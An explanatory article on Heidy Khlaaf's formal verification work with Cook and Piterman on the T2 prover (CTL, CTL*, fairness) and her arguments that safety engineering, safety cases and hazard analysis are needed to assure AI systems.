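# Heidy Khlaaf's formal verification research and her view of AI assurance

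## What it means to prove that a program is correct

Heidy Khlaaf is a computer scientist and safety engineer. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies artificial intelligence and the power of the companies behind it. Her doctorate, from University College London, is in formal verification, the mathematical proof of facts about programs. Her AI Now biography lists safety audits of systems from drones to large nuclear power plants, the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, and a post as engineering director at the security company Trail of Bits. *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*, an Oeko-Institut article on her work, says she joined AI Now in 2024. Her early research dealt with proofs, the strongest kind of evidence anyone can have about a program, and knowing what they consist of makes her later views easier to follow.

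### Testing and proof

When a program passes a test, the result is evidence about that run, and about other runs only to the extent that they resemble it. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years. Programs that run several processes at once are even harder to test, because the result can also depend on which process moves first. Owicki and Lamport (1982) wrote that such a program "can withstand very careful scrutiny without revealing its errors", and concluded that only a rigorous proof can make anyone sure of it. Hardware has the same problem. Intel once had to recall a large number of Pentium processors because of a design bug, and Clarke and Lerda (2007) report in *Model Checking* that researchers showed soon afterwards that formal verification could have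 caught it.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification in every possible run. It takes a mathematical model of the system, a specification (a precise statement of what the system must or must not do), and a sound procedure to connect the two, which is to say a procedure that never declares a false statement true. Researchers write the result like this:

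M ⊨ φ

In the formula M ⊨ φ, M is the model, φ (the Greek letter phi) is the specification, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The procedure is used to establish that the formula is true and is not part of the formula itself.

Clarke and Lerda use an alarm clock as their example. The model M is a graph with four states (off, on, ringing, snoozed) and arrows for the moves between them. An arrow leads from ringing to snoozed, but none leads from on to snoozed, since nobody can snooze an alarm that has not rung. The statement φ is that the clock is never ringing and snoozed at once. Checking the four states proves φ, because none of them carries both labels. This check covers every possible run of the clock, even though there are infinitely many because it can ring and snooze any number of times.

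The set-up for programs is the same, but with more states. *Branching-time reasoning for programs* (Cook, Koskinen and Vardi, 2011) defines a model as a triple M = (S, R, I), where S is the set of states, R the set of permitted steps from one state to the next, and I the set of states in which the program may start. A state records the current line of the program and the value of every variable. M ⊨ φ means that φ holds at every state in I.

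The proof is only about M. If the real clock has a sticky button that the graph leaves out, the clock can still misbehave even though the theorem remains true. The proof also doesn't show whether the alarm rings at the right time, because φ doesn't include that requirement.

### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides what one has to prove about a program into safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property holds if the program never reaches a defined bad state, and a liveness property holds if something required eventually happens. Earlier work had dealt with programs that compute an answer and stop, for which one had to prove that the answer is right if the program stops, and that it does stop. Lamport later recalled that few programs with several processes are supposed to stop, so he had to generalise both conditions.

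Locks are the usual example of safety and liveness properties. A lock is a variable that processes use to take turns with something they share, such as a printer or a bank balance. A process takes the lock, does its work and releases the lock. "Two processes never hold the lock at the same time" is a safety property, and "a process that takes the lock always eventually releases it" is a liveness property. Neither implies the other. If the first process keeps the lock forever, no two processes ever hold it together, but the other processes wait forever. If the lock does not check whether a process already holds it, two processes can hold it at once and overwrite each other's work, even if every process releases it promptly.

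Even together, the two properties may not be enough for a programmer, since an unlucky process could lose the race for the lock every time it comes free. Lee, a computer scientist at Radford University, therefore uses a stronger liveness property in lecture slides, that a process trying to get in must eventually succeed. Getting such small differences right is a large part of writing a specification.

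The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* on distributed systems explains that a finite sequence of events can violate a safety property, but only an infinite one can violate a liveness property. If two processes held the lock at the same time, the record of the run includes that moment. But if a process has held the lock for the whole test, it might still release it at the next step. Testing can therefore expose a broken safety property, while liveness requires some argument about the program itself.

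### Programs with infinitely many states

Cook, Koskinen and Vardi give a small program that shows what such an argument looks like. Slightly simplified, it does the following, with x = 1 meaning that it holds the lock and x = 0 that the lock is free:

1. Set x to 1.
2. Pick any whole number n.
3. While n is greater than 0, subtract 1 from n.
4. Set x to 0.
5. Either go back to step 1 or idle forever.

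The method used for the alarm clock can't determine whether this program always eventually releases the lock. Since n can be any whole number, the program has infinitely many states, and a procedure that lists them one by one never finishes. Verification researchers call such a program infinite-state.

The property is nonetheless easy to prove. Each pass through step 3 makes n smaller, and the loop ends when n reaches 0. A whole number cannot go down forever without reaching 0, so step 3 always ends and step 4 follows. This short argument covers all of the infinitely many starting values of n. A quantity like n here is called a ranking function. It assigns each state a value from a well-ordered set, in which no value can decrease forever, and every step of the loop lowers that value. Much of automated verification for infinite-state programs consists of getting a computer to find such arguments.

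A physical computer has finite memory, so its programs are never really infinite-state, but they can still have too many states to explore. A single 64-bit variable has 18 quintillion possible values, two such variables have the square of that, and Clarke and Lerda describe this "state explosion" as one of the main limits on methods that explore states. The choice of model M still matters, because an answer that is correct for one model can be wrong for another. Suppose a typing error makes step 3 add 1 to n where it should subtract, and n starts positive. The loop never ends if M uses true whole numbers, but if M uses 64-bit numbers that wrap round to negative values when they overflow, the loop ends after up to nine quintillion passes.

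No procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every property, whether the program has that property. The reason is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a procedure H could determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. D then runs forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H answers, so H is wrong about at least one program.

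The same limit applies to locks. If an arbitrary program P that does not touch x replaces steps 2 and 3 above, the lock becomes free exactly when P stops, so a procedure that decided every liveness property would also solve the halting problem. Safety properties are no easier. If a forbidden state comes directly after P, the program avoids that state exactly when P runs forever. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable. No single method can decide every case, but methods can still succeed on many programs, including the one with the lock.

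### LTL, CTL and CTL*

Temporal logic is a language for specifying what happens over time, precise enough for a machine to work on. In it, F means "eventually", at this moment or some later one, and G means "always", from this moment on. Both describe a single run. A means "on every run from here", and E means "on at least one run from here". The alarm clock property becomes AG¬(ring ∧ snooze), which means that on every run, the clock is never both ringing and snoozed.

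Three logics differ in how they allow these symbols to combine. LTL (linear temporal logic) is about single runs, and its formulas have one A at the front, often left unwritten, and no other A or E. CTL (computation tree logic) is about the choices open at each state, and every F or G must come directly after an A or an E. CTL* allows any mixture and contains the other two. Here is one formula from each, about the lock program:

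- LTL: A FG(x = 0). "On every run there comes a point after which the lock stays free for good." This is false, because the program can choose to go back to step 1 every time.
- CTL: AG[(x = 1) ⇒ AF(x = 0)]. "Whatever state the program has reached, if it holds the lock there, then on every run from that state the lock eventually comes free." This is the liveness property proved above, and it is true.
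- CTL*: E GF(x = 1). "There is at least one run on which the program holds the lock again and again, without end." This is true as well.

*On Automation of CTL∗ Verification for Infinite-State Systems* (Cook, Khlaaf and Piterman, 2015) points out that the last formula belongs to neither of the smaller logics. LTL has no E, and CTL would require another A or E in front of the F, which changes the meaning. EG EF(x = 1) means "there is a run along which it always remains possible to take the lock". Suppose a program can idle for any length of time, then take the lock once and never again. On the run that idles forever, taking the lock always remains possible, so the CTL formula is true. But no run takes the lock again and again, so the CTL* formula is false. The CTL formula concerns what could still happen at each state, while the CTL* formula concerns what does happen along one run. Reasoning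 about both together makes CTL* hard to automate, and Khlaaf worked on this problem with Byron Cook and Nir Piterman.

### Sound and complete

A prover is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a prover that answers "don't know" to everything is sound and one that answers "true" to everything is complete. For infinite-state programs and a logic like CTL*, no prover can be both. If a program has a single starting state, either a property φ or its negation holds there, so running a sound and complete prover on both in parallel would always eventually settle which one holds. That is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

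Builders of provers choose soundness over completeness when they can't have both. For example, Cook, Koskinen and Vardi's method turns a program and a property into a second program. Their main theorem states that if the second program can never return "false", the original program has the property. The theorem does not establish the converse, so when the tool fails to find a proof, the property may be false, or it may be true but the tool is unable to prove it. Cook, Khlaaf and Piterman likewise write that their procedure is not complete.

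Some automatic methods search for errors without trying to prove that there are none. Bounded model checking, which Clarke and Lerda also describe, looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps. Any violation it finds is a real one in the model. Finding none within 50 steps doesn't rule out a violation at a later step, unless one can also show that if any violation exists, one exists within 50 steps. The known bounds on how many steps must be checked are often too large to be useful.

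### Assurance and the safety case

An engineer deciding whether a reactor's shutdown software may go into service needs more than a proof that a model M satisfies a property φ (written M ⊨ φ). Someone must also argue that M resembles the reactor and that φ is the right property to require. This work belongs to a different profession, which has its own standards. In *Standards We Love*, a conference talk she gave while a consultant at the London safety firm Adelard, Khlaaf described the verification community as largely unaware of those standards.

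The profession's general term is assurance. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) quotes an international standard that defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Here the claim is about safety, and the document that argues for it is called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. A case for flying a drone over open sea therefore does not cover flying the same drone over a city. Stroud traces safety cases to the official report on the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, in which 167 people died on a North Sea oil platform. British offshore operators must now show that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to people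 as far as is reasonably practicable.

Proof has a limited place in a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a report that Khlaaf co-wrote, notes that a claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute directly, so the writer of the case has to break it down into claims that evidence can address. The report offers five building blocks for this: splitting a claim up, replacing it with a claim about an equivalent object, making it more precise, attaching evidence to it, and calculating or proving it. The writer should also look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, such as a hazard that nobody considered or tests that covered too little. For a formal proof, the obvious defeaters are a model that does not match the machine and a specification that misses what matters.

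"Safety" means different things in formal verification and in engineering. In formal verification, a safety property states that something never happens. "The doors never unlock while the train is moving" is a safety property, and a prover might establish it beyond doubt for a train whose passengers cannot get out of a burning carriage. "The score never falls below zero" is also a safety property, even in a computer game that could not hurt anyone. "The emergency brake eventually engages" is a liveness property, which states that something eventually happens, so a brake that engages after an hour satisfies it, although people may die if the brake fails. Engineers use "safety" to mean the prevention of harm, which depends on the software's surroundings as much as on the software. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues,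 2020), another report Khlaaf co-wrote, states that "safety is a system property" and may not be a relevant property of a single component at all. Engineers can assess a component's properties, such as timing or reliability, but someone must then argue that those properties, combined with everything else in the vehicle and on the road, keep people from harm.

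## The proofs Khlaaf built with Byron Cook and Nir Piterman

Khlaaf did her doctoral research with Byron Cook, who worked at University College London and Microsoft Research, and Nir Piterman of the University of Leicester. Between 2014 and 2017 the three published four papers on automatically proving temporal properties of infinite-state programs, and her thesis combines the methods into one framework. The first paper made CTL proofs faster, the second allowed fairness assumptions, the third covered CTL*, and the fourth added statements about the past. The later methods all use a CTL prover as a component.

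### From TERMINATOR to T2

The work went into T2, a verification tool that replaced an older one, TERMINATOR. TERMINATOR began in 2005, according to the project page, *T2 Temporal Prover*. It proved that programs terminate, which matters for code like device drivers because a driver that never returns can hang the computer. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2006) described a prover that could handle code fragments of more than 20,000 lines, including pointers and nested loops.

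*T2* (Brockschmidt, Cook and colleagues, 2015), which Khlaaf and Piterman co-wrote, presents the T2 tool as the first public release from the TERMINATOR project. T2 proves termination by trial and error. It proposes a ranking function for a loop and adds an error state that the program reaches only if some pass fails to lower the function's value. A separate safety prover then checks whether the program can reach that state. If it can, T2 uses the offending run to build a better ranking function. If T2 can't find a better one, it looks for a set of states that the program can keep returning to, which would prove that the program can run forever.

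With a limit of 300 seconds per program, T2 settled 1,069 of 1,222 benchmark programs, proving that 627 always stop and 442 can run forever. AProVE, a closed-source rival that also includes T2's techniques, settled 1,034, proving that 641 always stop and 393 can run forever. T2's lead therefore comes entirely from the programs that can run forever. T2 still did well in the experiments of *Termination analysis with interpolation-based transition invariant generation* (2026), where it solved 1,002 benchmarks, while the paper's own new prover solved 761 and two other tools solved 562 and 525.

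### Faster proofs in CTL

In *Faster Temporal Reasoning for Infinite-State Programs* (2014), Cook, Khlaaf and Piterman gave T2 a new way to prove CTL properties. The method works through a formula from the inside out. For each part, it computes a precondition at each line of the program, meaning a condition on the variables that makes that part true there.

One of their examples is, in effect, this program:

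1. Set y to 0 and x to any whole number.
2. While x is 0 or less, either add 1 to x or leave it alone.
3. Set y to 1.

The property is AG EF(y = 1), which means that y can still become 1 from any state the program reaches. The tool starts with the inner part, EF(y = 1), and tries to prove the opposite, that y never becomes 1. A safety prover finds a counterexample in which x rises above 0, the loop ends and y becomes 1. The tool then works backwards along that path to find the condition that must hold at each line for the rest of the path to be possible. In the loop the condition is y = 0, and after the loop it is x > 0. Every state that the program can reach meets the condition for its line, so the property holds.

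The speed comes from reusing that one path for every line it passes through, while earlier tools repeated much of the reasoning. Cook and colleagues tested 30 properties and their negations on code of 29 to 1,050 lines, much of it from Windows and the PostgreSQL database server. On the largest fragment, T2 took 67 seconds to prove that whenever b is 1, u eventually becomes 0, while two earlier tools ran out of time at 3,000 seconds. On a 370-line fragment, T2 took 2.3 seconds to check another property, and the earlier tools took 2.5 and 1,681 seconds. On some small programs one of the older tools was faster, in one case taking 0.3 seconds when T2 took 1.0.

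The older tool, Q'ARMC, did much better in the comparison that Brockschmidt and colleagues published a year later. Both tools solved all 56 checks, with T2 averaging 2.7 seconds and Q'ARMC 3.6. The 2014 paper's claim of "orders-of-magnitude" improvement holds for its own experiments but not for the later comparison.

### Ruling out unfair runs

Many liveness properties hold only under certain assumptions about the rest of the system. Suppose a driver takes a lock, calls a Windows function until it succeeds, and then releases the lock. If the function can fail forever, the driver may never release the lock. A programmer would usually want to ignore that case and check whether the driver works correctly assuming the function eventually succeeds. This kind of assumption is called a fairness constraint, and its general form is "if p happens infinitely often, then q happens infinitely often".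 Here, p might be a call to the function and q a successful return.

CTL can't express such an assumption, because it concerns whole runs. Cook, Khlaaf and Piterman, in *Fairness for Infinite-State Systems* (2015), build it into the program instead. They add a variable n that holds a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) and restrict each step of the program:

- If q holds, n may take any new value.
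- If p holds and q does not, n must go down.
- If neither holds, n may stay the same or go down.

An unfair run has infinitely many p's but only finitely many q's. After the last q, n would have to go down infinitely often, which a natural number can't do, so the run gets stuck. A fair run can always continue if n starts high enough, and takes a high enough value at each q, to last until the next q. Ranking functions use the same fact to show that a loop ends, while here n forces unfair runs to end so that the prover can ignore them. The method also marks where the original program stops, so that it doesn't confuse those places with the artificial dead ends.

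The reduction to ordinary termination works because n can take any of infinitely many values in a single step. No such reduction can exist for programs with finitely many choices at each step, because for them termination under fairness is a strictly harder problem.

Cook and colleagues ran the tool on seven programs of 20 to 374 lines, with and without a fairness constraint, and the result changed for every program. On a 374-line Windows driver, the tool proved in 19 seconds that the driver eventually releases a lock it has acquired. Without the constraint, it found a counterexample in 14 seconds. For one driver, the property held without the constraint and failed with it, because the property required a certain run to exist and the constraint ruled that run out.

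### The CTL* prover, step by step

The variable n in the fairness method is a prophecy variable, an extra variable whose value guesses a future choice. For CTL*, Cook and colleagues use prophecy variables more widely, to turn facts about runs into facts about states. Their example is a program with one loop:

1. Set x to 1.
2. Either repeat this step, leaving x alone, or go on to step 3.
3. Set x to 0 and idle forever.

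The property is E FG(x = 1), which means that on at least one run, x is always 1 from some point on. This is true because the program can repeat step 2 forever. The hard part is finding the proof with a mechanical method that also works for other CTL* formulas.

The tool again starts with the innermost part, G(x = 1), which means that x is 1 from now on. This is true or false of a run, and a state at step 2 can lead either to runs that stay in the loop, which satisfy the formula, or to runs that leave it, which don't. CTL provers can only return sets of states, so the tool substitutes a stronger statement about states, AG(x = 1), which means that x stays 1 on every run from here. No state satisfies this, because the program can still leave the loop at step 2 and x is already 0 at step 3. The outer part of the formula, EF, then has no suitable state to reach, so the proof fails even though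 the property is true.

To repair this, the tool adds a prophecy variable n that decides in advance how often the program will repeat step 2:

1. Set x to 1 and n to any whole number, including negative ones.
2. If n is not 0, subtract 1 from n and repeat this step. If n is 0, go on to step 3.
3. Set x to 0 and idle forever.

If n starts at 3, it falls to 0 over three passes. The program must then leave the loop, and x becomes 0. If n starts at −1, it keeps falling and never reaches 0, so the program never leaves the loop and x stays 1. Apart from n, the new program has the same runs as the old one. But each value of n at step 2 now allows only one run, so a statement about every run from a state is also a statement about that one run.

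The proof now goes through in three steps:

1. The CTL prover looks for states that satisfy AG(x = 1). These are the states at step 2 with n < 0, since any other value of n leads to x = 0.
2. The prover looks for states from which the program can reach one of those states, to deal with EF. The answer is again n < 0 at step 2. A negative n stays negative, and an n that is 0 or more never becomes negative, because the program leaves the loop at 0.
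3. The original program has no n, so the tool has to remove n from the condition. The formula begins with E, which requires only one suitable run, so one suitable value of n is enough. The condition becomes ∃n (n < 0), "there is a number n below 0". This is true, for example for −1, so the property holds.

If the formula began with A, every value of n would have to work. The condition ∀n (n < 0) is false because n could be 3, and A FG(x = 1) is indeed false of this program. In other programs, a guess can be impossible to fulfil, such as n = 7 for a loop that always ends after five passes. The tool excludes guesses that leave the program stuck, with no infinite run.

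This example property is equivalent to the CTL formula EF EG(x = 1), although Cook and colleagues write that only CTL* can express it. If x eventually stays 1 on some run, that run passes through a state from which x can stay 1 forever. Conversely, a path to such a state, followed by a run from it on which x stays 1, forms a single run on which x eventually stays 1. The example still shows how the method works, and the method can prove properties that CTL cannot express, such as E GF(x > 0).

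### Results

The CTL* experiments consisted of 20 checks on fragments of Windows and PostgreSQL and on eight toy programs, with code ranging from 6 to 393 lines. Nineteen checks gave the expected answer, each in at most 32 seconds, and one timed out after 3,000 seconds. Of the 19, the tool proved the property in 13 and failed to prove it in 6. In four of those six, it also proved the negation, which shows that the property is false.

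There was no other automatic tool to compare it with, so these results show that the method can work but not how good it is. They also test the extra power of CTL* less than one would expect from the formulas, because two standard equivalences, the one above and the matching one between A GF and AG AF, are enough to rewrite 13 of the 20 properties in CTL.

*Verifying Increasingly Expressive Temporal Logics for Infinite-State Systems* (Cook, Khlaaf and Piterman, 2017), a longer article in the *Journal of the ACM*, presents the CTL* method again and extends it to statements about the past, such as "Whenever the program releases the lock, it took the lock earlier." A run can have many futures but only one past, so the tool doesn't need to guess. It adds history variables, which record what has already happened.

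According to the University of Leicester's entry for *Verifying Increasingly Expressive Temporal Logics for Infinite-State Systems* in the 2021 UK research assessment, the 2015 conference selected the CTL* paper as a best paper, and other researchers later reused the benchmarks or the prophecy technique, including Oded Padon and colleagues in a 2018 paper. Padon also co-wrote *Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (Lotan, Elad and colleagues, 2026), in which prophecy variables predict how many steps remain until a certain event.

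A decade after the CTL* paper, Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2025) presented a CTL* method for infinite-state programs in *Branching Bisimulation Learning*. T2 was still the only existing tool they could find to compare it with. Their method sorts a program's states into finitely many classes that behave alike, and it was faster than T2 on T2's own CTL* benchmarks. It is incomplete too, because some programs' states can't be sorted this way. It also excludes variables that can take any of infinitely many values in one step, and T2's prophecy variables are of this kind.

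### Why the CTL* method is incomplete

Cook and colleagues prove that their CTL* procedure is sound, but it isn't complete. This is partly because the termination and safety provers it calls are incomplete, and partly because of a limitation specific to prophecy variables.

In the example, one number was enough to fix the whole run, but it isn't when one loop sits inside another. Suppose an outer loop runs forever, each pass of an inner loop sets y to 1, and leaving the inner loop sets y to 0. If y starts at 0, it stays 0 on the run that leaves the inner loop immediately every time. But the prophecy variable for the inner loop covers only one visit and takes a new arbitrary value for the next. It can be 0 now and 5 next time, so no state satisfies AG(y = 0), and the method can't prove E FG(y = 0) even though it is true.

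To fix the whole run in advance, the starting state would have to contain the number of passes for every future visit, an infinite sequence such as 3, 0, 5, 2, .... There are uncountably many such sequences, so no numbered list can contain them all. Any list omits a sequence that differs from the first listed sequence in its first entry, from the second in its second entry, and so on. A finite set of integer variables has only countably many combinations of values, so it can't represent every sequence. Removing all the open choices would need uncountable branching, and Cook and colleagues attribute their one timeout, on a ten-line program, to this limit.

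The fairness method doesn't have this gap. Its main theorem holds in both directions, so the method fails to find a proof only when one of the provers it relies on does.

### What the tools guarantee

A proof by T2 is a strong guarantee, but it covers only T2's model of the program, which is limited to integer variables and simple (linear) arithmetic. The CTL and CTL* papers state that their tools do not support recursion, concurrency or the heap (memory that a program requests while it runs). For the fairness tests, Cook and colleagues first converted concurrent programs into sequential ones.

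A correct proof about T2's model of a program can mislead because of how T2 treats the heap. Brockschmidt and colleagues explain that when T2 translates a C program, it ignores writes to the heap and lets every read from the heap return any value. Suppose a program stores a 1 on the heap, reads it back, and opens a valve only if the value is 2. The program never opens the valve, but the model can. The model's runs include all the real ones, so a proof that the model never does something also holds for the program, but a proof that some run opens the valve does not carry over, because that run may exist only in the model. Cook and colleagues warn in the CTL paper that the heap abstraction in their experiments can make results unsound for properties that begin with E. Their CTL* experiments also used an abstraction that adds runs, and many of the properties there begin with E.

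The soundness theorem covers the procedure, but the software that implements it can still have bugs. In the 2014 experiments, the new CTL tool and its predecessors gave different answers in a few cases. Cook and colleagues attributed this to bugs in the earlier tools. Byron Cook and Eric Koskinen had built one of those tools and acknowledged that it had bugs. The termination experiments are more reassuring, since no two provers gave contradictory results on any of the 1,222 programs.

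## Khlaaf's case that large neural models fall short of safety-critical standards

In an interview for the first 2025 issue of the Oeko-Institut's magazine, *eco@work*, Khlaaf said AI is unsuitable for applications where precision and safety are critical. She said AI systems' accuracy problems persist because the systems produce "outcomes based on statistical and probabilistic inferences" and do not reason or work from facts. A companion article, *Beyond artificial safety*, reports her view that nobody should use AI for decisions that affect people's safety or livelihoods, such as those in border control or autonomous weapons. She still sees benefits in automating dangerous manual work in factories, and she wants AI to support people rather than replace them.

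One of her examples in the interview is Microsoft training language models to speed up the approval paperwork for nuclear plants. Khlaaf objected that producing the documents is "a safety process in itself", presumably because an engineer who has to argue in writing that a shutdown system works may discover that it doesn't.

Two later appearances suggest the same view, although the descriptions of them are not in her own words. In June 2026 she was a guest on *Computer Says Kill*, a podcast series by Computer Says Maybe about AI and the military. In their notes, the hosts accuse the AI industry of shrinking an established field of engineering and replacing it with "sham" safety benchmarks. She was also one of ten experts in a WIRED article of 10 November 2026. According to the summary on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, she distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims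 about extinction and pointed to the existing field of risk assessment.

The case in the interview is weak on its own. A statistical method can be very accurate, and nuclear engineers work with probabilities all the time. The claim that AI systems don't reason has also become harder to defend as models have improved. Khlaaf makes a better argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper she wrote at Trail of Bits in March 2023. This argument doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Her main points are that alignment is not safety, that software does not fail the way hardware does, and that nobody has defined the conditions under which a general-purpose model is supposed to work.

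### Alignment and safety

AI researchers often treat safety as a matter of alignment, meaning that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf classifies alignment as a system requirement, which in engineering is a statement of what a system must do to meet its stakeholders' needs. Safety engineers ask what harm a system could cause, even when it does exactly what its stakeholders wanted.

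Her example is a self-driving car. A system requirement is that the car must get into the correct lane for an approaching turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement but violate the second by cutting in front of a lorry and forcing it to brake hard.

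Khlaaf writes that even a system with well-meant specifications creates hazards that nobody has explored, so someone still has to carry out a risk assessment. This anticipates the objection that a fully aligned car would also be a safe one, since human values include not hitting lorries. Her argument is a good reason to do more than alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment contributes nothing to safety, and her own earlier work counts against that stronger claim. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022), which she wrote with four OpenAI colleagues, presents a method for finding the hazards of code-writing models and lists alignment as one of six sources of hazards. Another hazard in the paper shows why she wants to keep alignment and safety separate. If someone gives the model a specification for a weapons system and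 the model helps to build it, the model has done what its user intended, which is how the paper defines alignment.

### Systematic failures

Khlaaf objects to AI auditors borrowing techniques that rest on failure rates for physical parts, in particular failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a system could fail. Parts such as relays and valves wear out, and engineers can test many identical ones, measure how long they last, and calculate how often a system built from them will fail.

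Software doesn't wear out, but it can have what engineers call systematic failures. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, defines a systematic failure as one whose cause can be removed only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads wrongly access the same variable at the same time. The failure recurs whenever the same timing does, and replacing the computer doesn't help.

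Khlaaf explains that safety engineers first identify the hazards and decide how much risk is tolerable. Where the risk is too high, they add a safety function, such as an automatic shutdown, and give it a target called a safety integrity level (SIL). For hardware, they can use measured failure rates to show that it meets the target. For software, they use more rigorous development and checking methods at higher levels, a practice known in Britain's nuclear industry and elsewhere as production excellence.

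She sees two obstacles to doing the same with machine learning. Engineers can't yet quantify the new kinds of failure well enough to say which risks are tolerable. And the methods that justify confidence in ordinary software, including static analysis (examining code without running it), formal verification and comprehensive testing, don't transfer to a trained model. The design of such a model, she writes, "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn".

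Khlaaf goes a little too far when she writes that software failures cannot be measured as random ones are. A software fault always causes a failure under the same conditions, but those conditions may arise unpredictably, so one can estimate how often the fault will cause failures in a particular use. The estimate is valid only for that use. If a program mishandles leap years, years of trouble-free operation on other dates does not show that it will work on 29 February.

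### No stated conditions of use

In vehicle automation, the operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, and a safety assessment covers only the stated conditions. Similarly, aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, rather than certifying aircraft in general.

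General-purpose models have no such boundary on their use. The same model may draft an advertisement, summarise a patient's notes and write code for a factory, and a wrong word has different consequences in each. Khlaaf concludes that the number of possible uses makes their risks intractable to evaluate. She thinks it would be a mistake to start by trying to assess a model for every conceivable task.

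Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately. An assessor looks for hazards in combinations of five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. In one of her examples, a skin cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin misses cancers in darker-skinned patients. In another, a calculation in a self-driving car produces an invalid number, which reaches the speed limit setting and causes uncontrolled acceleration.

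The 2023 paper is therefore more constructive than the interview. It aims to help developers and auditors gain confidence that an AI system has dealt with its risks, which would be pointless if no AI system could ever do so. But its method rates each hazard by likelihood, from A to E, as well as by severity, from 1 to 4, and Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that estimating likelihoods for AI systems is an open problem. In the Codex analysis, which uses the same scale, the decision to stop operations can depend on that estimate. The analysis gave a rating of 2B, "critical" and "probable", to the hazard that buggy code in a prompt leads the model to write more bugs. A 2B rating requires stopping operations and fixing the problem at once. With controls such as static analysis, the analysts expected 2C, which leaves senior management to accept or reject the risk. An assessor can use Khlaaf's method to find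 hazards, but needs something else to show that the remaining risk is small enough.

### Links to her work on verification

Khlaaf draws on formal verification in several of these works. The earliest is the 2020 report on autonomous road vehicles by Bloomfield and colleagues, from the TIGARS project. She and Philippa Ryan, a colleague at Adelard, wrote the report's note on verifying machine learning. They explain that traditional formal methods rely on engineers being able to work out what a program does from its design and source code. This fails for a neural network, because its behaviour also depends on what it learned in training. The phrase about how a model learns and what it learns first appears in this note, with a reference to a 2003 NASA report on neural network controllers.

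Khlaaf and Ryan then examine pointwise robustness, the property that most researchers had tried to prove about neural networks. An image classifier is robust at a given image if every image within a certain mathematical distance of it gets the same label. This specification is precise enough for provers to work on, but the two found it of little use for assurance. A proof about a thousand test images doesn't cover the next image the camera takes. The distance is also a poor measure of what people see, since one picture can look almost identical to the original while another, equally far from it, looks completely different. And an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can just cover the sign. Khlaaf and Ryan conclude, "we fail to see the claim for which pointwise robustness can provide support".

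The note is more favourable to a prover called Reluplex, which other researchers had applied to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had already built ACAS Xu as a large table that turns sensor measurements into steering advice. A neural network was to replace the table, so the researchers had existing requirements to check it against. Khlaaf and Ryan expected that some of the planning software in autonomous vehicles might be suited to similar verification, but they wrote that some vision systems may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for safety.

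Khlaaf and Ryan also tried a commercial analysis tool on YOLO, an open-source program that recognises objects in images. The tool examined the ordinary C code around the neural network and found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero during training, and unchecked memory handling that could load wrong but plausible values into the network. In 2020, they treated most of the problem as a gap in research, and they recommended more analysis of this kind, new specifications for machine learning, and collaboration between machine learning researchers and verification specialists.

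A second link is the evaluation of OpenAI's Codex. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which Khlaaf co-wrote, contains a first hazard analysis, and the 2022 framework describes the method behind it. Earlier researchers had mostly measured the code that came out. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that this is moot without a specification to compare the code with, and they grade a model by how complex a specification it can handle. Their scale borrows from formal verification:

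- keeping track of several variables that depend on one another
- safety and liveness properties
- concurrency, including three kinds of fairness between processes
- hyperproperties, which compare several runs of a program, for example to check that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs

Strong fairness, one of the three kinds, requires that if a process is infinitely often able to run, it runs infinitely often. It has the same form as the fairness constraint that Khlaaf, Cook and Piterman built into T2 seven years earlier.

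Codex could handle two or three related variables but struggled with four. It could write code that avoided division by zero or exited a loop at the right time, but none of its attempts at fairness or synchronisation was correct. Human experts made these judgements without numerical scores, and the model is now long out of date. The scale could still be used to assess a newer model, but it measures how well a model writes programs, and reaching the top of it would not prove any properties of the model itself.

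None of these works cites T2 or Khlaaf's papers with Cook and Piterman. The 2022 framework cites Lamport for temporal reasoning. Khlaaf openly applies the ideas of formal verification to AI, but it is an inference that building provers led her to her present view.

### A reconstruction of the argument

Comparing Khlaaf's argument with the three things a proof needs (a model M, a specification φ and a sound procedure) helps to locate the difficulty, though she doesn't lay out her argument this way.

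Khlaaf is right that the design of a training program doesn't determine what a model learns, but this is less of a problem for verification than one might expect. After training, the network is a fixed mathematical function, specified exactly by its stored numbers. A verifier can examine that function without considering how the network learned it, as the Reluplex researchers did.

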